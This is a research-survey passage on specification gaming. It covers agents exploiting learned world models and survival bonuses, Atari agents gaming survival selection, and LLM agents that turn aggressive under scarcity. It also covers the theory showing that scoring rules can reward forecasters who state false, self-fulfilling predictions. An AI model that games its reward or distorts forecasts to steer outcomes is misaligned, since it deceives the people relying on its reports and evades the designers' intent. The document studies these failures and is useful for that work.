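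Some suspicious results turn out to be genuine. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for a standard logic problem and got solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected to find a fault in the scoring, but when they ran one of these solutions on every possible case, it was right every time. It relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Whether that counts as an exploit depends on whether anyone needed the rules to work in a different order.

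The collection probably leaves out the most troublesome cases, since researchers can only report exploits they notice. The published ones tend to be easy to see once someone looks, like a toppling tower or an empty list. The second Q\*bert bug had been in the game through decades of play, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of it when it was found.

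## Experiments that select or score agents for staying alive

### Evolving a controller inside a learned game

Anecdotes about gamed measures usually rest on one surprising agent and its maker's explanation. An experiment can also score the same agent on both the measure used to select it and the task the designer cared about. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this with agents that evolved to stay alive in a neural network's imitation of a video game.

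The game was Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a version of the shooter Doom for AI research. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The scenario has no explicit reward, so Ha and Schmidhuber scored each run by the number of time steps the player survived, "to mimic natural selection". A run lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if a player averages more than 750 steps over 100 runs.

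They first recorded 10,000 runs by a player that moved at random, and trained two networks on the recordings. One compresses each frame into 64 numbers. The other is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from step to step as a kind of memory. It computes a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers and a probability that the player dies, based on the current 64 numbers, the player's action and the hidden state. A program can use the recurrent network in place of the game by drawing a sample from this distribution, treating it as the next moment of the game and feeding it back in, for any number of steps.

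The agent that evolved in this learned world, called the controller, had only 1,088 adjustable weights. Ha and Schmidhuber set them with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible sets of weights instead of the population that other evolutionary algorithms keep. Each generation, it draws candidates from the distribution, scores them and moves the centre towards the best. It also stretches the distribution along the directions in which good candidates differed from the old centre, so that it searches further in those directions next time. Here it drew 64 candidates per generation, ran each one 16 times and used the average survival time as the candidate's fitness. None of these runs used the real game, so a controller's fitness depended entirely on what the recurrent network predicted.

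In early experiments, a controller learned to move so that, in some runs, the monsters never fired. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish, which is impossible in the real game. The network only approximates Take Cover and does not even track the number of monsters. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually reaches states unlike those in the recordings, and that the network's predictions are wrong in those states. This is an extremal failure, like that of the hiding forager.

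The controller also had unusually good access to the recurrent network it was exploiting. Only 64 of its 1,088 inputs described the current picture, and the other 1,024 came from the network's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to the internal memory of a game engine. A human player sees a fireball only once it is on the screen, but the controller could respond to the conditions inside the network that lead to one.

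### How randomness narrowed the gap

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the learned world more or less random by changing a setting called temperature, which rescales the network's probabilities before each sample. For an event that either happens or does not, and to which the network gives probability p, the probability at temperature τ becomes

p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ))

At a temperature of 1, this equals p. Lower temperatures make likely outcomes even more likely, and higher ones make rare outcomes more likely. Suppose the network gives a monster a 2 percent chance of firing at each step. Over 2,100 steps, it fires about 42 times at temperature 1 and about 69 times at 1.15. At 0.5 it fires less than once on average, and at 0.1 it effectively never fires.

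Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures, then tested them in the real game over 100 runs. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
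| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best previous entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the time limit in the learned game but did slightly worse than a random player in the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the monsters in the learned game at this temperature fail to shoot whatever the agent does, so the controller probably didn't get its score by putting out fireballs. When no monsters shoot, nearly every candidate gets a nearly perfect score, so fitness has almost no covariance with skill at dodging and evolution can't select for it.

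Added randomness made the monsters fire, so a controller had to act to survive. It also made the vanishing trick less reliable, because the trick depends on the network responding to certain movements in a particular way, and a random draw can interrupt the sequence. Randomness disrupts dodging less, since dodging works on any fireball that appears. Too much randomness made the learned game so hard that the controllers learned less, and the real score fell from 1,092 at a temperature of 1.15 to 753 at 1.30. The scores in the learned and real games were closest at 1.30, only 21 steps apart, so a small gap between them did not identify the best controller.

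Ha and Schmidhuber had to play the real game to find out which temperature to use, because the learned score was highest where the real score was lowest. The table seems to describe one evolved controller per temperature, so we don't know how much the middle rows would change if they repeated the evolution. The difference between 193 and 1,092 steps is much too large to come from luck in the 100 test runs.

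### Learned worlds since 2018

Training in learned worlds has since worked on far harder games. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned from recorded play and from practice inside a learned model of the game. Dreamer 4 and most similar agents use reinforcement learning instead of evolution, which means that training adjusts one agent towards higher reward. Both methods favour whatever behaviour the model scores highly, even when the model is wrong.

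Those mistakes still matter, particularly for robots. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for robot arms inside a learned video model, and they give an example in which the model shows a successful grasp while the real arm fails. They think such errors grow because the model builds each prediction on its own earlier frames, so small errors accumulate, and because a controller moves away from the model's training data as it improves. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes the result as a controller that drifts towards the model's errors and seems to improve in the model while its real success rate falls. *VLAW* (2026) notes that learned models tend to be over-optimistic because successful demonstrations dominate their training data, and it adds real runs that include failures.

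Jiang and colleagues used two main remedies. They started some of the imagined runs close to the moments where the controller had been failing, which left the model fewer steps to predict. Partway through, they retrained the model on 1,000 new runs by the improved controller. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 percent for controllers that had started with very few demonstrations. An earlier method with the same budget of outside data reached 50.9 percent and made no progress on the longest tasks. Jiang and colleagues also had a better video model than the earlier method did, so the remedies don't explain all of the difference.

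Exploitation does not always appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task where an agent swings up a jointed pendulum and found only small differences. It attributes this to the agent looking only a short way ahead and making a new plan at every step.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the problem. It calls a learned model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order from the real world. A controller that makes fireballs vanish and one that dodges them are such a pair. The paper proves that exploitable pairs are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Unless a model scores every policy the same, it either ranks all of them exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair. The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal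 is, or whether a search will find it. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent may look before reversals above a chosen size become possible, which fits the success of short imagined runs.

### Bonuses for not falling over

Walking tasks usually run in an ordinary physics simulation, and the trouble comes from the score. Several standard benchmarks give a simulated robot points for moving forward, subtract a little for effort, and add a fixed bonus for every time step until it falls. The bonus seems sensible, since a robot has to stay upright to walk.

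Suppose the bonus is 1 point per step, and a walking robot earns another 0.5 points per step for its progress. A run ends after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls.

| Robot | Steps before falling | Score with bonus | Score without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1,000 (no fall) | 1,000 | 0 |
| Beginner | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Improving walker | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| Skilled walker | 1,000 (no fall) | 1,500 | 500 |

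The skilled walker has the highest score in both columns, so the written objective favours walking. But a walker has to last 667 steps before it overtakes a robot that stands still, and even one with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at each step averages about 950 points. A learning method that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score will therefore tend to stop improving once the robot has learned to stand still. Standing still scores less than skilled walking, whereas the vanishing fireballs could earn a perfect score.

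*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) uses a search method that resembles evolution. It tries random changes to a controller's weights in opposite pairs and moves the weights towards the better of each pair. The benchmark's Humanoid task gives a survival bonus of 5 points per step, so a figure that stands still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points, and one that topples forward at the very end earns more than 5,000. The search found controllers that made the simulated robots stand still for the whole run. Mania and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's designers probably added the bonus to help controllers that choose actions partly at random, which can't stand still anyway.

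During training, Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus for staying upright, but they kept the standard score for evaluation so that their results could be compared with other people's. The search then found Humanoid controllers that averaged over 11,500 points, the highest figure reported at that time. Up to 5,000 of those points still came from staying upright. Earlier studies had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 points to judge how quickly a method learned the task. A robot could pass the first by standing for 500 steps, and the second by staying upright for a full-length run and walking very little. Mania and colleagues judged these thresholds meaningless for locomotion and used 6,000 instead.

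With the survival bonus removed, the humanoids moved, but not always in the usual way. Across 100 repetitions with different random seeds, some hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Removing the bonus would not suit every task. If a robot with no bonus loses points for effort and cannot yet make progress, it can score higher by falling at once, because the fall ends the run and stops the loss of points.

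The rule that a fall ends the run also affects what evolves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes what happened when Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule from a humanoid walking task. They were searching for as many different gaits as possible, and assumed that none could keep both feet off the ground. The robot fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. The researchers considered this a discovery, but the usual rule would have prevented it by ending the run when the robot fell.

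### Birth and death as the only selection

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, removed the score. Their agents occupied a single row of cells, and each had a small neural network and its own copy of a game. At every time step, an agent had some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. An agent disappeared when it met the game's condition for death. Once the row filled up, agents that lived longer left more copies.

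In the simplest test, agents pushed a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and died when the pole tipped too far. The first 200 lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 agents, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row. Surviving was practically the same as having the intended skill, because the pole never stops tipping and agents had to keep correcting it.

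The Atari games gave agents more opportunities to exploit the survival criterion. In Pong, an agent died when its opponent scored a point. The opponent was a fixed program, and agents evolved to hold the paddle at a spot where it always returned the ball, so the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ends the game, so agents evolved to shoot all the aliens but one and then dodge its fire. In one version of Boxing, an agent died as soon as a punch landed on it. Agents evolved to stand in a corner and punch constantly, which kept the opponent walking up and backing away until time ran out. In another version, an agent died when it fell behind on points. Strong boxers spread first, but reaching 100 points ended the match early, so boxers that won more slowly replaced them.

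Schmidgall and Hays then required agents in some worlds to earn energy by performing a task, and changed the energy rules in one of those worlds. The table shows how behaviour changed with the rules.

| World | Rule | What evolved | Stricter rule | What evolved then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Never concede a point | An endless rally | Also score regularly | A position that scores and never concedes |
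| BattleZone, a tank game | Keep some of five lives | Avoiding other tanks | Also destroy tanks to eat | About 20 tanks destroyed per life |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | Touch targets to gain energy | Spinning the arm through every target position | Movement also costs energy | Slow, precise reaching |

Schmidgall and Hays conclude that worlds with an energy requirement are less prone to exploitation. The results mostly support this, although the spinning arm evolved in such a world, and the new Pong position still relied on a quirk in how the ball bounces off the side of the paddle. The requirement helped because agents had to do the intended task to stay alive. In BattleZone, this comes close to writing a fitness function and giving out the score as food. They present the first solution they obtained in each world, which guards against selecting the most striking results but doesn't show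 how often repeat runs would end the same way.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates agents whose rewards evolve, so selection shapes their behaviour indirectly. Each agent inherits a set of weights that determine how good or bad it feels, in effect, to eat, to move, and to see prey or predators. It starts life with a random neural network and learns to collect these rewards. It dies if its energy runs out, and its chance of reproducing rises with its energy. The inherited rewards serve as proxies for survival because selection keeps those that happen to help agents survive and reproduce.

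In a 2024 study with food but no predators, Kanagawa and Doya found that eating became rewarding, as expected. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some cases, which saves energy, and strongly positive in others. The strongly positive reward surprised them because it made agents too active to forage efficiently. In the later study, movement became rewarding for prey in every run, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that constant exploration was beneficial.

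They also expected prey to evolve fear, in the form of a negative reward for seeing a predator. Prey often did, and their fear was stronger when predators had larger mouths, which made prey easier to catch. But in two of the five runs under standard conditions, most prey evolved to find the sight of predators rewarding. These prey also found one another's company strongly rewarding, so living in groups may have replaced individual escape. In another run, two lineages coexisted, one that gathered in larger groups and one that turned away from predators more sharply. Someone who took the prey's survival as evidence of fear would have been wrong in the two runs where most prey found predators rewarding.

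Agents evolved no fear of fixed pits that drained 10 units of energy, roughly what a prey animal needs to keep in reserve. Kanagawa and Doya take this as a sign that active hunting matters. But unlike predators, the pits neither moved nor killed outright, and the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

### Survival in a very large population

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, ran worlds of up to a million grid squares, with populations above 60,000. The agents received no reward. Each had its own neural network and needed water, energy and a building material called biomass, which it passed on to its offspring.

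In one set of experiments, Bejjani and colleagues simulated a beach. Agents without a compass usually died of thirst when they wandered inland, and their biomass stayed where they died. Over time this moved food from the sea to the land, and in medium-sized worlds the population starved. Agents with a compass could evolve to walk inland, eat and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues counted a run as a success if the biomass lying on land fell by at least 10 percent. They ran each condition four times, and the table shows three of the five world sizes.

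| World size | With compass: foraged inland | With compass: died out | Without: foraged inland | Without: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In the medium-sized world, survival perfectly indicated whether a population could forage inland. It was a poor indicator in the largest world, where all four populations without a compass lasted the full two million steps but only one passed the test for foraging inland. In the smallest world, one population learned to forage inland but died out anyway. How well survival indicated the skill thus depended on the size of the world, which has nothing to do with the skill. The test results were close in the largest world, where even populations with a compass removed only 11 to 16 percent of the biomass.

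In a second set of experiments, set at sea, Bejjani and colleagues gave some agents vision. These agents moved less, ate more and formed larger populations. Their populations were also more stable over time, by a margin the researchers did not expect. About three quarters of the sighted agents' attacks killed something, which may reflect skilled hunting, but some blind populations also had high kill rates when agents had bunched together, and attacking a crowd presumably takes little aim. Bejjani and colleagues say that such confounding factors make the cause hard to determine.

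### Language models in survival worlds

Agents run by language models can also live and die in simulations without having been selected for survival. In 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put such agents into a world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. The agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather food, share it, attack or reproduce. When food was extremely scarce, attack rates exceeded 80 percent for the strongest models. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, compliance fell from 100 to 33 percent.

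Masumori and Ikegami attribute this to the models' original training, which seems right. The models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people generally try not to die. An agent's death in the simulation did not change the language model behind it, so the deaths of agents that failed to avoid poison could not make the model more likely to avoid it. In Schmidgall and Hays's worlds, by contrast, a Pong player that keeps a rally going forever has no information about death, and its behaviour spread because other players disappeared. One could separate the two causes by describing the same energy rules to a language model without mentioning death. The new wording might well change the model's behaviour, but it could not affect the Pong players, which are given no written rules.

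*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in an evolutionary process that selects for survival. The agents are "warriors", short programs for the 1984 game Core War. Two or more warriors start at random places in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, so it can plant an instruction that crashes an opponent that reaches it. The last warrior still running wins. The language model, which does not change during the process, writes new warriors and edits existing ones, and the evolutionary process uses the battle results to select which warriors to keep.

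In the simplest version, each warrior evolved to defeat a single opponent. Kumar and colleagues then tested the evolved warriors against 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or drew with 283 of these, or 96 percent, but any one of them beat only about 28 percent. Each had specialized against the opponent it evolved to defeat. The collective figure is much higher because it counts a human-written warrior as matched if any of the specialists beat or drew with it.

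They then ran the process in rounds, with each new warrior evolving against all the previous winners. Warriors from later rounds did better against the human-written programs, even though those programs played no part in selection. The later warriors also behaved more alike across independent runs. A warrior that has to outlast a dozen opponents can rely less on any one opponent's weaknesses, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers could rely less on one sequence of predictions when the temperature was higher.

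Both teams could measure the gap between score and goal because they had a second test that selection never used. Such tests are easy to run in worlds this small, where 100 runs of Take Cover last under two hours of game time and a few hundred human-written warriors are available as opponents. Gap sizes such as 2,086 steps against 193 apply only to those games and settings.

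## Theory: when a score for accuracy rewards changing the world

A designer who wants agents to understand their world, not just survive in it, can score them on how well their predictions match outcomes. This score is fair only if the predictions don't affect the outcomes, although it looks harder to game than survival. Drivers avoid a road where a traffic service forecasts a jam, and customers may bring down a bank by withdrawing their savings after a newspaper forecasts that it will fail.

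The bank forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it helps cause the outcome it predicts. The traffic forecast is self-defeating because it makes the jam less likely. We have to judge each one against the probability of the event after people have reacted to the forecast. If p is the stated probability and f(p) is the probability that results from stating p, the forecast is accurate when f(p) = p. Such a value of p is called a fixed point.

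If small changes in the statement cause only small changes in the outcome, at least one fixed point exists. For a yes-or-no event, the graph of f(p) starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. If the reaction is sudden, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and nothing else does, an outbreak follows every forecast of one half or less and never follows a higher one, so every forecast is wrong.

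There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose forecast of the probability of a bank run affects its readers so that 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate if printed. A newspaper that cared only about being right could print any of the three, and its choice would largely decide whether the bank survived.

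### A false statement with the best score

Suppose that stating p makes an event happen with probability

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The only fixed point is p = 0.5. A designer scores the forecaster by squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so lower is better. The expected error is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

This equals 0.25 at p = 0.5, its highest value for p between 0 and 1, and 0.1 at both p = 0 and p = 1. The only accurate prediction, p = 0.5, therefore gets the worst score, and the two most extreme predictions tie for the best, though both are false.

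Splitting the error into two parts shows how this happens:

expected squared error = (f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part measures how far the statement is from the truth. The second is the variance of the outcome, which even a perfectly informed forecaster could not avoid. In ordinary forecasting, the forecast does not affect the second part, so only the first matters.

| Stated probability | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy | Variance of outcome | Expected error |
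|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.0036 | 0.1924 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.0036 | 0.1924 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.100 |

If a forecaster states a probability of 1 and this raises the event's actual probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the forecast is wrong by ten percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the expected squared error. But the outcome is also less uncertain, which lowers the expected squared error by 0.16.

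Here, causing the event and preventing it score equally well. Changing f slightly, to f(p) = 0.12 + 0.8p, breaks the tie. The accurate forecast is then 0.6, but stating 0 gives an error of 0.12 and stating 1 gives 0.08. The best-scoring forecaster therefore states 1, which makes the event happen 92 percent of the time, whether it is a bank run or an economic recovery.

This is a causal failure in which the score is the proxy and knowledge of the world is the goal. It requires no planning beyond the current question. Even a myopic learner, which is meant to improve only its present score and ignore effects on later ones, can gain from changing the world, because a prediction that helps make itself true raises its own score.

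### Proper scoring rules under influence

Statisticians like squared error because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that if an event has probability q whatever the forecaster says, stating q gives a better expected score than stating any other probability. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is also strictly proper. For both scores, this guarantee assumes that the forecast has no influence on the event.

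Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail without that assumption. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between the extremes, there is a world in which that fixed point is the only one but some other statement scores better. This can happen even when the probabilities move by less than the statement does. If the scoring rule is twice differentiable and f is drawn at random from a family that is smooth and sufficiently spread out, then with probability 1 no fixed point away from the extremes is the best-scoring statement.

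In the tilted example, moving the statement from 0.6 to 0.61 makes it wrong by 0.002, which adds 0.000004 to the error. It also moves the event's probability to 0.608, which lowers the variance by about 0.0017, some 400 times as much. Near a fixed point, the error added by a small misstatement grows with its square, while the change in variance is proportional to the misstatement itself. A small exaggeration in one direction or the other therefore nearly always improves the score. The untilted example is an exception because variance is flat at its peak, but there the fixed point is the worst statement.

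The possible error of the best-scoring statement depends on the slope of f. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues derive an upper bound on this error equal to half the slope. In their simulations, the error reaches this bound for slopes up to 0.5. It falls for steeper slopes because a strongly influenced outcome follows the statement closely, so moderate influence can produce a more misleading forecast than strong influence does. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and an accurate statement of 0.52, the best-scoring statement is 1, and the event then has probability 0.76. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated influence, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Because these simulations were so artificial, we can infer little about real forecasts from this figure.

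For yes-or-no events, choosing a different scoring rule can help. If the slope of f is bounded, some proper rule brings the best-scoring statement as close to accurate as desired. However, the penalty for a given misstatement must then vary enormously across the range of probabilities, and this variation grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. A program trained on such a rule might learn to distinguish 66 from 67 percent but barely learn to distinguish 50 from 51. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy, and when the prediction's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

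Another approach is to punish misstatements separately. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits with an expected fine that grows as the statement departs from the probability the event would have had anyway. The worked example is a case of Chan's "drift" model, in which the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. In the tilted version, a fine equal to the square of the misstatement lowers the best statement from 1 to 0.8, and a fine ten times as large lowers it to about 0.61. Chan proves that no finite fine makes honesty exactly optimal under a strictly proper rule, unless the original probability is 0, one half or 1. Honesty is optimal if the forecaster instead receives a constant payment minus the fine. But the auditor must be able to recognise a misstatement, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an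 algorithm.

Boeken and colleagues remove the reward for predictability from the score itself. If the same forecast produces several outcomes, one can estimate their variance and subtract it, which leaves only the inaccuracy. For n outcomes that include the event with frequency r, the estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

On average, this gives 0.01 for a statement of 1 in the worked example and 0 for a statement of 0.5, so the honest statement gets the better score. Two outcomes per forecast are enough to make the score correct on average, but it would be very noisy. A simulation can supply more outcomes by replaying the same moment. The corrected score still doesn't determine what happens to the bank, since forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all have zero inaccuracy.

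Forecasters can sometimes avoid the difficulty by making conditional forecasts. In the Covid-19 example, they could state the probability of an outbreak with distancing and the probability without it. If the forecast affects the outbreak only through the policy, neither probability depends on what the forecaster says, so an accurate forecast is possible again. But the usual scores can still reward a lie. Suppose a manager will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second. An honest forecaster sees the first chosen and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who lies that the first has a 20 percent chance sees the second chosen and has an expected squared error of about 0.19. Nobody finds out about the lie, because the first project never starts. Boeken and colleagues, who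 adapt this example from earlier work on decision markets, prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general elicit correct conditional forecasts when the forecasts affect the choice.

### Stable models and optimal models

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework with the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In this framework, the distribution of cases and outcomes depends on the choice of model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces.

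They then distinguish two ways for a model to be best. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produced, so retraining on those data would return the same model. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as a hindsight comparison of models on the data one has, and optimality as a counterfactual comparison on the data each model would have produced. In the worked example, the stable statement is 0.5 and the optimal ones are 0 and 1.

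Perdomo and colleagues mainly studied when repeated retraining converges. They proved that it converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards at or above some minimum rate) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases. For squared error and a single probability, "weakly enough" means that the slope of f is below 1. They also proved a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, but in the worked example that limit is 1.6, which excludes nothing because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

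*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. In the paper's example, this happens when the data's response to the model is between half the convergence limit and the limit itself, which for squared error means a slope between 0.5 and 1. The worked example, with a slope of 0.8, falls in this range. A forecaster that starts at 0.9 and retrains on the results moves to 0.82, then to about 0.76, and eventually approaches 0.5. Its forecasts become more accurate in every round, but its expected error rises from 0.15 towards 0.25.

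Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, and recommend learning how the data respond to the model and then minimising performative risk directly. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability, because in their setting the stable forecasts are the honest ones. Which is better depends on what the prediction is for. A lender that bears the losses may want low risk however it is achieved, although its borrowers might object to some of the methods. Someone who reads a forecast to learn about the world wants a stable one. A designer who scores agents on prediction in order to evolve understanding wants the same, so a performatively optimal agent may be gaming that designer's specification.

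The field has kept this framework. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the distributions those models induce. It also cautions against equating the subject with Goodhart's law. That seems right, since a forecast can make itself false even when nobody is optimising a score.

### Gradient learning compared with selection

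Two training procedures can use the same squared error and push a forecaster in opposite directions. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example states 0.9, which makes the event's probability 0.82. Ordinary supervised learning treats the observed outcome as fixed and moves the statement towards it. The average gradient is 2(p − f(p)), or 0.16, so the statement falls and, over many rounds, approaches 0.5. The gradient of the expected error, including the statement's effect on the outcome, is 0.6 − 1.2p, or −0.48. A learner that followed this gradient would raise its statement towards 1.

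Selection among whole agents compares realised scores, which already include the effects of any influence each agent had. It computes neither gradient. For example, two agents might each live in their own copy of the world.

| Agent's statement | Resulting probability | Misstatement | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.226 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.154 |

Selection favours the second agent, which is twice as wrong. With mutation and enough generations, the population moves to 1, or to 0 if it began below one half. Luck slows this down, because each agent would have to make about 100 predictions before the expected difference between their average scores was twice its standard error. If each made only a handful, selection in any one generation would mostly reward luck. But luck has no preferred direction, so influence would still push the population towards 0 or 1 over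 many generations.

It matters that each agent has its own world. Suppose instead that both predict the same event and that only the first agent's statement affects it. If the first states 1, the event has probability 0.9. The second can then state 0.9 and have an expected error of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the first. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses this kind of competition to address the problem with conditional forecasts. It considers predictors in a zero-sum contest for accuracy, where one gains exactly what another loses. It proves that they have no incentive to influence which action a decision maker takes, and that only zero-sum competition achieves this. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes. Models that had already learned to do so unlearned this behavior faster under zero-sum training than when the experimenter only removed the incentive.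 An evolutionary simulation lacks this protection if an agent's influence mostly affects its own surroundings and so mostly improves its own score.

The incentive to change the world depends on whether the training signal includes the effect of the prediction. Whether a method uses gradients does not settle this. Reinforcement learning often uses them, and it rewards an agent for the results of its outputs. Population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst of many learners with altered copies of the best, can combine gradient learning within each learner with selection between them. Experiments with it have tested whether the selection restores the incentive when the gradient learning lacks it.

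A learner with no incentive to influence the world may still do so. In the bank-run example, a forecaster that treats outcomes as given drifts to 90 percent if it starts at 65 percent and to 10 percent if it starts at 55, so its starting point determines whether the bank fails. Oesterheld and colleagues see it as an advantage that such procedures do not select among fixed points to serve a goal, but they acknowledge that honesty is only one of the things to want from a powerful predictor.

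### The Predict-O-Matic debate

The abstract results leave open whether a realistic machine would exploit its influence. AI safety researchers argued about this in 2019, after Abram Demski published the short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". In the story, a company's staff disagree about how their machine, which learns to predict almost anything, will affect the world. An intern argues that many predictions could make themselves true, so the machine must choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts towards predictions that would have been correct in the past, so it might cycle between predictions and never reach a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine's inner workings to a prediction market, in which a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else expects. Demski later explained that none of the characters was meant to be entirely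 right.

Two days after the story appeared, John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would not seek fixed points by default. Learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. A predictor might learn that the world contains a machine called Predict-O-Matic without giving that machine any special place in its calculations, and Maxwell calls such a predictor a dualist. It also cannot use its own forecast as an input while it is still computing that forecast. Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who believes that a share is overvalued, realises that publishing this view would lower the price, and looks for a column that would stay true once printed. Somebody would have to build that extra step into a machine.

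Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about self-models. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a predictor that needs to represent itself could be simpler if it used the same machinery to predict and to represent its own predicting. Maxwell answered that nothing in the training data indicates that the two are the same. Similarly, a compression program has no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. They did not settle the question, which is partly an empirical one about what large models learn.

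Lukas Finnveden replied that training could favor self-fulfilling predictions whether or not the predictor had a model of itself. He agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed archive of situations and outcomes would probably not look for fixed points, since it cannot affect the outcomes that determine its score. But if it makes predictions in the real world and the trainer scores them afterwards, models whose predictions come true will tend to survive. Maxwell thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the supervised learning discussed in the post. Finnveden answered that people might set up such a system while believing they were doing supervised learning. The worked example supports Finnveden's claim about selection, although selection may favor a false statement over the fixed point.

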